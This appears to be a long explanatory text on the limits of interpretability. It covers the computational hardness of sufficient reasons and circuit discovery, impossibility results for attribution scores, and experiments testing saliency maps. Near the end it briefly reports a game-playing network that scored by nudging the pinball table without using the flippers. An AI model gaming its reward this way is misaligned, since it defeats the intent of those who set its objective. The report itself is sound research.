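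A sufficient reason is a criterion for part of a class. The editor's statement, for example, applies to every long paper in small type, and one accepted paper of this kind would refute it. But a class can have a short criterion without short sufficient reasons. A network with a million binary inputs that outputs 1 when more than half of them are 1 has a one-line criterion, but the smallest sufficient reason for an output of 1 lists 500,001 inputs. So proving that sufficient reasons are long or hard to find does not prove that no usable criterion exists.

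The simplest way to check a proposed sufficient reason is to run the model on every completion. If an image has 1,000 black-or-white pixels and the proposal fixes 980 of them, the other 20 can vary, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 completions, few enough for a computer to run a small network on all of them. If the proposal fixes only 900 pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ completions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and checking them at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. The shorter proposal would be more informative if true, because it covers more images, but checking it this way takes far more computation.

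For some models, we can check a sufficient reason without trying every completion. Suppose a model has four binary inputs and outputs 1 when 5a + 3b + 2c + d is at least 6. All four inputs are 1, and we want to know whether a = 1 and b = 1 are a sufficient reason for the output. We only need to check the completion with the lowest sum, where c and d are 0. The sum is then 8, so the output is 1 in every completion. To find a smallest sufficient reason, we can fix the inputs with the largest contributions, one at a time, until the lowest possible sum is at least 6. Fixing a alone allows a sum of 5, so we need two inputs.

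This shortcut does not generally work in a network with hidden layers. Turning on a pixel may raise the output through one neuron and lower it through another, and which effect is larger can depend on the other free pixels.

### How hard the questions are for different models

Computer scientists classify problems by how the required time grows with the size of the input. They consider a problem tractable if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as n² or n³. Barceló and colleagues compared models by asking which questions about them are tractable. Their results involve four classes of harder problems:

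- NP contains yes-or-no problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, although finding one may take much longer. Scheduling is a typical example, since it is easy to see whether a timetable has clashes.
- coNP contains problems where a "no" is easy to check, for example with one counterexample.
- Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that would still involve an NP-type search if a computer could solve every NP problem instantly. "Is there a small set of pixels such that all completions get the same output?" has this form, because it combines a search for a set with a claim about all completions.
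- #P contains problems that ask for the number of solutions.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nearly all experts believe that complete problems for these classes cannot be solved in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

| Question about a model and an input | Decision tree | Network without hidden layers | Network with hidden layers |
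|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is this set of values a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k values? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many completions get the output 1? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

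Networks with hidden layers are hard to analyse because they can represent any logical formula. If all inputs are 0 or 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(1 − x) outputs "not x". A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) outputs 1 only if all three inputs are 1, so it computes "and". One can connect such neurons into a network that outputs 1 exactly when its inputs satisfy a long list of logical conditions.

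Now take an input for which this network outputs 0. The empty set is a sufficient reason for this output if the network outputs 0 on every input, which is true only if no input satisfies all the conditions. Deciding whether a list of conditions can be satisfied is an NP-complete problem, so a fast way to check sufficient reasons in every network would also give a fast way to solve every problem in NP.

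The table also lists finding the smallest sufficient reason as a hard problem for decision trees. Finding one sufficient reason is easy, because the answers along the path from the first question to the result are sufficient. However, the path may include unnecessary answers. For example, a tree might ask about colour first, then about shape on both branches, and accept all cylinders. For a red cylinder, the path gives "red and cylinder", although "cylinder" alone is sufficient. In a large tree, finding the smallest sufficient reason requires comparing many branches that may overlap in complicated ways.

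People reading the tree may not care whether a shorter reason exists, since they can understand the path without knowing. A question about a model can therefore be computationally hard even when people find the model transparent. Counting completions for a network without hidden layers is another example. The exact count is #P-complete, but Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can approximate it efficiently, whereas for networks with hidden layers even a good approximation cannot be computed efficiently under standard assumptions.

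Barceló and colleagues also compared networks of different depths. They showed that finding the smallest change to an input that alters the output is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, provided that the weights do not have too many digits. The result assumes that each level of a hierarchy of problems, defined through circuits that take majority votes, is strictly harder than the one below it. This gives some support to the common belief that shallow networks are easier to interpret. However, Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they note that how models compare depends on the questions chosen. For example, counting completions is easier for decision trees than for networks without hidden layers, but finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder.

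### Searching for circuits

People who look inside a network usually ask about neurons instead of inputs. They may want to find the smallest circuit that can perform a task. A network with 40 neurons has about 1.1 trillion subsets of neurons, and each additional neuron doubles that number.

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with brains. In *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, Sharma (2020) proves that it is PSPACE-hard to find minimal "degenerate" sets of neurons, which are enough for a behaviour when all other neurons are switched off, and also to find "vital" neurons, whose loss eliminates the behaviour. Both problems are therefore at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, which includes everything in NP. This holds even if each neuron has few connections and the weights come from a short fixed list.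 The proof is for models of biological circuits, so the result doesn't automatically apply to a classifier that computes its output in a single forward pass.

Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) argue in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* that understanding circuits would still be computationally hard even if many practical obstacles disappeared. They also report a proof that the task is inapproximable, so accepting a nearly optimal answer would not generally make it easy. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) apply complexity theory to the search for circuits in artificial networks. They point out that researchers have been designing and testing search methods without knowing how hard the underlying problems are.

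Checking that a circuit gives the right output for one input takes one forward pass. Checking that it does so for all inputs, as a general criterion requires, can be as hard as the logic problem above. If we delete every hidden neuron from the network that imitates a list of conditions, the remaining circuit always outputs 0. It is faithful to the whole network if and only if the conditions cannot all be satisfied at once, so checking its faithfulness means solving the logic problem.

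Researchers can make the search for a minimal circuit manageable by using a weaker definition of minimal. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which examines networks that propose mathematical formulas to fit data, counts a circuit as minimal if removing any single component lowers performance by at least a set amount. Checking a circuit of 40 components therefore takes 40 tests. A further step that looked for smaller circuits rarely found any.

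Passing this test does not rule out a smaller circuit made of different components. In the example with four inputs, b, c and d together are a sufficient reason because they add up to 6, and none of them can be dropped. But a and d are also sufficient, and removing inputs one at a time from b, c and d would never lead to that smaller set. This may matter little for understanding a network, because an explanation with three parts can be as useful as one with two. It matters more if someone claims that the network has no simpler way of doing the task.

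*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims at automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. The hardness results don't exclude such guarantees, because they only rule out a method that is fast for every network. A method could still be fast for many of the networks people use.

### Worst cases and trained networks

The hardness results all concern worst cases. No known method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly, but most instances may still be easy. Engineers regularly solve large instances of NP-complete scheduling problems. The networks in the proofs were deliberately built to contain logic puzzles, and there is no obvious reason why training on photographs would produce anything similar.

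The history of deep learning gives some support to this reply. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that networks train and generalise better than classical theories can guarantee or explain. They expect a successful theory to predict average behaviour accurately instead of proving worst-case bounds, and they report regularities that recur across networks and tasks. If trained networks share much of their structure, methods that exploit it could work even though they would fail on a network built to defeat them.

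The theory that Simon and colleagues describe mainly predicts coarse statistics, such as how the error falls as networks grow. Just as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without knowing where any molecule is, a researcher may be able to predict a network's error rate without knowing why it reports a tumour in a particular image. Simon and colleagues hope that their approach will support the study of networks' internal mechanisms, which they compare to biology, but it does not replace that study. Nobody has yet identified a property of trained networks that makes the hard questions about them easy. Until someone does, the claim that trained networks are far from the worst case rests on experiments with particular networks and methods.

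### What attribution scores leave open

Attributions, which score each input's contribution to the output, are easier to compute than sufficient reasons because they don't guarantee anything about all completions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what one can infer from these scores about how the output would change if an input changed. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would help, and a doctor whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

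Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores it gives an input's features add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output for a baseline, which may be a black image or a collection of training examples. A method is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

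For Network A, completeness requires the scores for the red cylinder to add up to 1 − 1 = 0 when the baseline is the blue box, since both objects get the output 1. SHAP and Integrated Gradients each give colour 0 and shape 0, although changing either one alone would change the output. With the red box as the baseline, the scores must add up to 1 − 0 = 1. The colour gets 0 because it is the same as in the baseline, so the shape gets 1. With the blue cylinder as the baseline, the colour gets 1 and the shape gets 0. All three pairs of scores are correct by the methods' own definitions.

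An example with one input explains why the scores can also mislead people about direction. Suppose a bank's model uses only income, in units where the baseline is 0 and the applicant's income is 10. The model's output is 0 at the baseline and 4 for the applicant, so completeness requires a score of 4. Here are two models that fit:

| Income | 0 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the first model | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
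| Output of the second model | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The output follows straight lines between these points. A slightly higher income would help the applicant in the first model and hurt them in the second. The score is 4 for both models because it depends only on the outputs at 0 and 10.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any score and any behaviour near the input, there is a model that has both, under two assumptions. First, inputs can vary continuously around the case in question, and some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood one is asking about. Second, whatever the behaviour in the neighbourhood, the class of possible models includes some that continue it outside with a function made of two linear pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

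To state the consequence, imagine a test that looks only at the score and reports whether the output depends on an input. Its sensitivity is the probability that it reports a dependence when there is one. Its specificity is the probability that it reports none when there is none. Both are measured for the least favourable model. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The test's sensitivity and specificity can add up to at most 1, which flipping a coin already achieves with 0.5 for each. If the sensitivity is 0.9, the specificity can be at most 0.1. The same limit applies to a test of whether raising an input would raise or lower the output.

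This is again a worst-case result, which rules out a guarantee for all models in the class, but the scores could still be informative for most trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at the average case, using the formulas axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and a is drawn from a bell curve. For a broad range of baselines, the score and the slope at x = 1 had different signs in 25 to 50 percent of cases. These models are too simple to satisfy the second assumption of the main theorem.

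They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables, such as credit applications and chemical measurements of wine, and three were collections of small images. For 20 examples per dataset, they varied one input at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in each direction and recorded how the output changed. In almost all experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the results about as well as random guessing. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images.

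The experiments suggest that the theorem is relevant beyond artificial models. They are less informative about how people use attributions for images, because Bilodeau and colleagues treated every pixel as a separate input and sampled ten pixels per test. A doctor who looks at a heatmap wants to know whether a region matters, and slightly changing one pixel may barely affect the output even if the region is important.

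*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result. Scores for single inputs cannot correctly represent even some very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but scores for groups of inputs can. For the red cylinder, a group score could express that colour and shape matter together. Somebody still has to find the right groups, and an image with 1,000 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible groups.

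Bilodeau and colleagues also describe what remains possible. For linear models, most attribution methods correctly identify how the output depends on each input. For any model that has a slope at the input in question, the slope shows what a sufficiently small change would do. For larger changes, one can change the input many times and run the model each time. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and we want to detect whether a change of up to 5 percent in one input can change the output by more than 1 percent. If we try n random changes and report a dependence when any of them has this effect, there are no false alarms, and the sensitivity is at least

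1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01 / 0.05)ⁿ = 1 − 0.6ⁿ.

Five runs are enough to reach 92 percent. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that exceeding 90 percent for ten inputs takes roughly 20,000 runs. That is still practical for most networks, but a region of 1,000 pixels would require too many runs without further assumptions.

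Someone with a precise question about a network is therefore better off testing the network directly than interpreting scores. This is encouraging for explaining networks by general criteria, because a criterion makes definite predictions that people can test this way. But these tests do not help people find a criterion to try.

### Several internal accounts of the same network

A network's internal structure could narrow down the choice of explanation if it supported only one account of how the network works. In a trivial sense it never does, because a layer's n neurons can be put in any of n! orders, along with their connections, without changing the function the network computes. In a ReLU network, one can also double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, or use any other positive factor, without changing the network's output for any input.

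These differences are harmless, since we can treat all such networks as one. Méloux and colleagues found a more serious problem in a small network trained to compute XOR. Tens of thousands of rival accounts of that network assign different logical operations to the same neurons. This is a count for one network, not a theorem about all networks. *ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of networks modelled on the wiring of animal brains, also notes that circuits sufficient for a computation are generally not unique. It concludes that a search method should not be judged by how much its circuit overlaps with a single reference circuit.

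Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about causal abstraction, a popular way of testing whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. Researchers choose a map from the network's internal numbers to the algorithm's intermediate results. They then run the network on one input, replace the part of its internal state that stands for an intermediate result with the corresponding part from another input, and let the network finish. If the output changes as it would if the same swap were made in the algorithm, researchers count this as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

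The map can itself compute a value that the hidden layer is supposed to compute. Suppose a hidden layer merely copies r and c, and later layers compute the correct output for the toy blocks. The proposed algorithm first determines whether colour and shape match. A map can translate the pair (r, c) into the pair (match, r), where match is 1 if r and c are equal. This loses no information, because match and r determine c. If we take a red cylinder, replace its match value with that of a red box and translate back, we get r = 1 and c = 0. The later layers then output 0, as the algorithm predicts. The test succeeds even though the hidden layer did not compute whether colour and shape match.

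Sutter and colleagues prove that, if the map may be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that meets five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts and digital images.
- Different inputs lead to different internal states in every layer, so no information about the input gets lost.
- In every layer, some internal state produces each possible output.
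- The network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

They consider these conditions reasonable for networks in practice. However, the theorem only proves that a suitable map exists. Constructing it may require perfect information about the network, and the map may fail on inputs other than those used to construct it.

Sutter and colleagues therefore tested whether a computer can learn such maps from examples. In one task, a small network received four objects and had to decide whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were equal. With linear maps, which can only form weighted sums, two of the three proposed algorithms fitted the early layers much better than the third layer. With non-linear maps, both fitted all layers almost perfectly, so the apparent evidence about where the network does each step disappeared.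 The most complex maps achieved more than 80 percent accuracy even on a network with random parameters. But the remaining algorithm stayed at about 50 percent with every type of map, which they attribute to the maps still being too small.

They also used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to predict the next name in a sentence. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the correct name is "Juana". Only the two larger sizes learned to do this. Non-linear maps nevertheless aligned the proposed algorithm with models of all sizes, and the alignment was perfect for models with random parameters, which cannot do the task. Testing the maps on new sentences of the same kind as their training examples did not expose this problem.

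By contrast, linear maps in this experiment came close to a perfect fit only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy followed a similar trend to the model's performance. This is a good reason to prefer simple maps, since they can distinguish a network that has learned the task from one that has not. But it does not prove that they find the right algorithm. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. Without an independent argument about how a network stores information, there is no principled way to decide how complex the map may be.

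The result is less of a problem for someone who wants a criterion than for someone who wants to know the network's true algorithm, because every algorithm in the theorem gives the same outputs as the network on the task's inputs. The choice between them matters only for inputs outside the task.

### Explanations shorter than the model

An explanation of the whole network should be much shorter than the list of its parameters. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) studies the trade-off between an explanation's complexity and its error. It uses algorithmic information theory, which measures something's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A basic result is that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs.

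An explanation that gives the correct output for every input is a complete description of the function that the network computes, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest description of that function.

This result applies to every network, but only if "simpler than the model" means shorter than the model's shortest possible description. The model's printout may be far longer than that, as it is for the network that checks whether more than half of its inputs are 1. We therefore cannot tell from the result whether a trained network has a short and perfect explanation. No general procedure can calculate the length of the shortest description, although any description we find gives an upper limit on it.

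Most functions have no short description, which can be proved by counting. Ten binary inputs can be set in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign each setting an output of 0 or 1. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ descriptions of up to 100 bits, so almost every function needs a longer one. But networks do not compute functions picked at random. A network with a million 16-bit parameters can be described in about 16 million bits, while a table of outputs for all black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels would have 2⁷⁸⁴ entries. The network is therefore extremely simple compared with a typical function of such images, although 16 million bits are still far too many for a person to take in.

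A short explanation of a network can be right for almost all inputs even when no short explanation is right for all of them. Suppose a network takes 1,000 bits as input and outputs 1 when more than half of them are 1, except on 1,000 inputs without any pattern, where it does the opposite. A complete description has to list the exceptions, which takes about a million bits. The criterion "more than half of the bits are 1" leaves them out and is wrong for only 1,000 of roughly 10³⁰¹ possible inputs. It would be excellent for most purposes, but poor if the exceptions were the images that a hospital handles every day, or if someone could find them and use them to fool the network.

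## Experiments on heatmaps and other scores for parts of the input

Attribution methods score the parts of a single input, such as pixels, words or the entries in a loan application, rather than describing the whole network. For images, software usually colours each pixel by its score to make a heatmap, or saliency map. Bilodeau and colleagues ruled out a general guarantee for some popular scores, but a heatmap might still help someone find a criterion for a particular network. Researchers have tested this in several ways.

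### Four ways to compute a score

The simplest score is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input. A computer finds it with the same calculus it uses in training, but treats the inputs as variables and the parameters as constants.

For the red cylinder, r = 1 and c = 1. In network A, whose output is |r + c − 1|, only the neuron that detects red cylinders is active, and its output rises by as much as r or c does. The gradient is therefore (1, 1). In network B, whose output is 1 − |r − c|, both neurons receive a sum of 0, where ReLU has a kink and so no definite slope. If we take the slope there as 0, as software usually does, the gradient is (0, 0).

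Yet both networks put the red cylinder in the class, and both outputs equal r as long as c stays at 1. A cylinder that is 90 percent red, for example, gets 0.9 from either network. Colour therefore affects B's output, although B's gradient could be taken to mean that it doesn't.

A zero gradient can also mislead at points where the function has no kink. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

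Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline that stands for the absence of information. The computer moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, calculates the gradient at points along the way and averages the results:

score of input i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × average slope for input i between x′ and x

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. For real networks, averaging the slope at 20 to 300 points along the line is enough.

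This is also why network A's scores for the red cylinder are both 0 when the baseline is the blue box. On the way from the box to the cylinder, the output falls from 1 to 0 and rises back to 1, so the slopes cancel. When the baseline is the purple block (r = c = 0.5), the output only rises, and both scores are 0.5.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The calculation for the red cylinder starts with the average output for all four blocks, which is 0.5. If we first learn that the block is red, the average for the remaining possibilities is still 0.5, so colour gets 0. When we then learn that it is a cylinder, the output is 1, so shape gets 0.5. In the opposite order, shape gets 0 and colour gets 0.5. Averaging over both orders gives 0.25 for each. With n inputs, the formula is

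φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of inputs that do not contain i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the average output when we know only the inputs in S. The pixels of a 100 by 100 image have 10,000! possible orders, so software has to estimate the result from a sample or make simplifying assumptions.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to model outputs. The paper proves that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores plus a baseline must add up to the model's output, missing inputs must get 0, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present.

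The proof does not determine how to average over unknown inputs. Suppose a network outputs 1 for red blocks and 0 for blue blocks, whatever their shape, and a shelf holds equal numbers of red cylinders and blue boxes. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages over the cases that share the known values. Since all cylinders on the shelf are red, learning that a block is a cylinder raises the average output from 0.5 to 1, and shape gets a score of 0.25 although the network ignores it. Lundberg and Lee also allow a common simplification that fills in unknown inputs independently of the known ones. Shape then gets 0, but the calculation includes red boxes, which the shelf does not contain.

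LIME, the last of the four methods, fits a simple formula to the network's behaviour around one input. For an image, the software groups neighbouring pixels into patches and makes many copies of the image, replacing some of the patches in each with the average colour of their surroundings. It runs the network on every copy and looks for the weighted sum of patches that best predicts the outputs, where copies with fewer changes count more heavily. The weights in this sum are the scores. For the red cylinder, with blue and box as the replacements, both properties score 0 if all four blocks count equally in the fit, and 1/3 if each change halves a block's weight.

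| Method, applied to the red cylinder | Network A: colour, shape | Network B: colour, shape |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients from the blue box | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients from the purple block | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley values over the four blocks | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| LIME, halving the weight for each change | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33 |

All of these scores are correct by their own definitions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, the path from it to the input, and the meaning of a missing input. The paper cites an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same output was below 0.5. (A value of 1 means that two methods rank the inputs identically by importance,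 and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.) Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report these choices with every heatmap. Readers would then know what a score measures, but they would still have to find the rule themselves.

### Where, but not what

None of the scores in the table shows that a block belongs to the class if its colour and shape match. The Shapley values for a red box are −0.25 each, so red has a positive score in a cylinder and a negative score in a box. Someone who had seen only the scores for the red cylinder would probably expect a red box to have a high output too. We could work out the rule from the scores for all four blocks, but only because each pair adds up to the output minus 0.5, so the outputs alone would have been just as useful.

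Heatmaps of photographs leave out even more, because they mark locations but not which properties the network used there. If the bright area covers a dog's ears, the network may have used their shape, the texture of the fur, or the contrast with the background. These possibilities lead to different predictions about how the network would respond to a line drawing of the same dog, which has the shape but not the fur.

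Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, presents a photograph of a dog with two heatmaps. One shows the evidence that the picture contains a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it contains a transverse flute, yet they look almost the same. A reader who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing, since it highlights the dog. Rudin criticises researchers for showing heatmaps only for the correct class.

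One photograph is not enough to show how often this happens, and other methods may produce maps that differ more between classes. But even two clearly different maps would not show which property of the highlighted area matters. Rudin concludes that, for important decisions, people should use models they can read directly. She reports that these models are often just as accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or the number of past crimes. Pixels are not such quantities, and she acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

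### Networks with random parameters

A heatmap can also look convincing when it has little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by erasing what a network had learned and checking whether its heatmaps changed. They used Inception v3, a large network for photographs, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They replaced the parameters of Inception v3 with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output, until nothing it had learned was left, and compared the new heatmap with the original after each step.

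Gradients changed a lot, and so did the maps of Grad-CAM, a method for networks whose layers apply the same small filters at every position in an image. For each filter in the last such layer, Grad-CAM averages the slope of the class score over all positions. It then adds up the filters' output maps, weighted by these averages, and sets negative totals to zero. By contrast, the maps of guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when every parameter was random. This method calculates gradients but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back to the input.

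The results for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. In the map for a photograph of a bird, people could still make out the bird after several steps of randomisation. The rank correlation with the original map also stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

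In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might have the label 7. The networks memorized more than 95 percent of these labels and did no better than chance on new images. The heatmaps from integrated gradients still showed the digits clearly, and guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit.

One reason is that some methods multiply the gradient by the input, as integrated gradients approximately does with a black baseline. The background of a handwritten digit has the value 0, so the product is 0 everywhere outside the digit, whatever the gradient is. Photographs have no such background, but outlines can appear in other ways. The researchers showed that in a network with a single filter of 3 by 3 pixels, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby neurons are active. The pattern of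 active neurons is constant across an even surface and changes at an edge. An edge detector that uses no network produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps.

A method that fails these tests cannot help with finding a criterion, because a criterion for the trained network should not fit a random one. Passing them is much weaker evidence that a method can help. The gradient passes, for example, yet it is (0, 0) for network B and the red cylinder. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that the results of all methods that leave the gradients unmodified change when the parameters are randomised. It offers a possible explanation that has little to do with faithfulness, which is that randomising the parameters makes the network's function less smooth and so adds noise to the gradients.

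Researchers still use the test for newer designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, an image classifier designed to be interpretable patch by patch. When the researchers randomised the parameters, the maps changed considerably, which they took as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. The result shows that the maps depend on training, but maps could depend on training, and so pass the test, while highlighting the wrong regions.

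### Shifted inputs

Another test is whether the heatmap stays the same when the network's behaviour does. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They made a second network that takes the same images with pixel values from −1 to 0. If a neuron in the first layer computes w·x + b and the new coding adds a constant m to every input value, changing the bias to b − w·m cancels the shift exactly. The two networks have the same weights and gradients and give the same output for every image.

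We can do this with network A by coding red as 0 and blue as −1, and a cylinder as 0 and a box as −1. The formula becomes

y = ReLU(r + c + 1) + ReLU(−1 − r − c)

The red cylinder now has r = c = 0. Its gradient is still (1, 1), but the gradient multiplied by the input drops from (1, 1) to (0, 0), although only the coding has changed.

The experiment with digits gave the same result. Gradients and guided backpropagation produced identical maps for both networks, while the gradient multiplied by the input did not. Integrated gradients gave different maps when the baseline was all zeros, but the same map when it was a black image, because the value for black shifted with the coding. Adding a checkerboard pattern to the inputs and again correcting the biases changed the maps even with the black baseline. Kindermans and colleagues also used a drawing of a cat to construct a shift that would produce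 a heatmap of their choice.

The problem with integrated gradients is the baseline. Adding the checkerboard to the baseline as well restores the original differences between input and baseline, and therefore the original heatmap. This fix requires knowing which input represents "nothing there" in a given coding. An auditor who receives a finished network from a company may not know this, and the company could choose the coding to make the heatmap look harmless.

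Guided backpropagation did well in this test and badly in the tests with random parameters, while integrated gradients with a zero baseline had problems in both. The tests therefore detect different faults, so a good result in one doesn't make the other unnecessary.

### The horse classifier and its source tag

Despite these problems, heatmaps have led researchers to discoveries. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two programs that recognise objects in photographs, a deep network and a Fisher vector classifier. A Fisher vector classifier is an older type of program that collects statistics about small patterns in several areas of an image and adds up the evidence with a linear formula. The two programs recognised horses about equally well, with average precisions of 81.6 percent for the network and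 80.5 percent for the older program.

The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the network to divide the output among the inputs. Each neuron's share is split among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron's sum of 4 consists of 3 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get three quarters and one quarter of its share. The heatmaps highlighted horses and riders for the deep network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they highlighted the lower left corner of some pictures, which contained a source tag, a line of text crediting the picture's origin. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed this in the years since the dataset's release.

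The researchers then removed the tag from a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains the name "Clever Hans" for such behaviour. Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language, but he relied on subtle facial expressions and could not answer without seeing the questioner's face.

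The heatmaps led to a criterion here because the tag was small, separate from the horse and usually in the same corner, so its location was enough to identify it. People also had a word for it already and could add or remove it without changing anything else, which allowed them to test the statement "a source tag makes the classifier report a horse" on new pictures. The heatmap only suggested this statement, and editing the pictures confirmed it, so the finding is less vulnerable to doubts about LRP. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that LRP heatmaps still show the outline of a bird after several blocks of a network have random parameters.

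The classifier relied on the tag for only some of the horse pictures. To find out what else it used, Lapuschkin and colleagues had a computer shrink the heatmaps to a common size and group those with similar patterns. The heatmaps for horses fell into four groups. One group highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other signs of a riding competition, and the other two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. Grouping the heatmaps is a step from single cases towards a general description, but a person still has to look at each group and say what its members have in common.

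The Fisher vector classifier is not a deep network, but the same procedure also exposed a shortcut in the deep network. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating their border pixels. In pictures of aeroplanes this mostly produced uniform blue areas, which the network had learned to use. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes earlier.

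In another case, the heatmaps provided only part of the explanation. A deep network learned to play a pinball video game and got excellent scores, but its heatmaps gave no weight to the flippers. By watching the game, the researchers found that the network never used them. It sent the ball over a scoring switch again and again by nudging the table gently enough to avoid a penalty.

### Signals that nobody has thought of

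Anyone who looked at the right corner could see the source tag. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied harder cases by training networks on images with planted shortcuts. The networks learned to estimate age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis from X-rays of knees, or recognise dog breeds. In each case the researchers marked the training images of one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

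To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that the network had put in other classes. They classed the network as defective if more than 85 percent of these images moved to the marked class, and as normal if less than 10 percent did so for every class and signal. They therefore knew what a correct explanation should contain, which is rarely possible with networks in practical use.

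For the tag, they compared the heatmaps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. They used a measure of visual similarity on which two random images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1.

| Method | Hand: uses tag | Hand: ignores tag | Knee: uses tag | Knee: ignores tag | Dogs: uses tag | Dogs: ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
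| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
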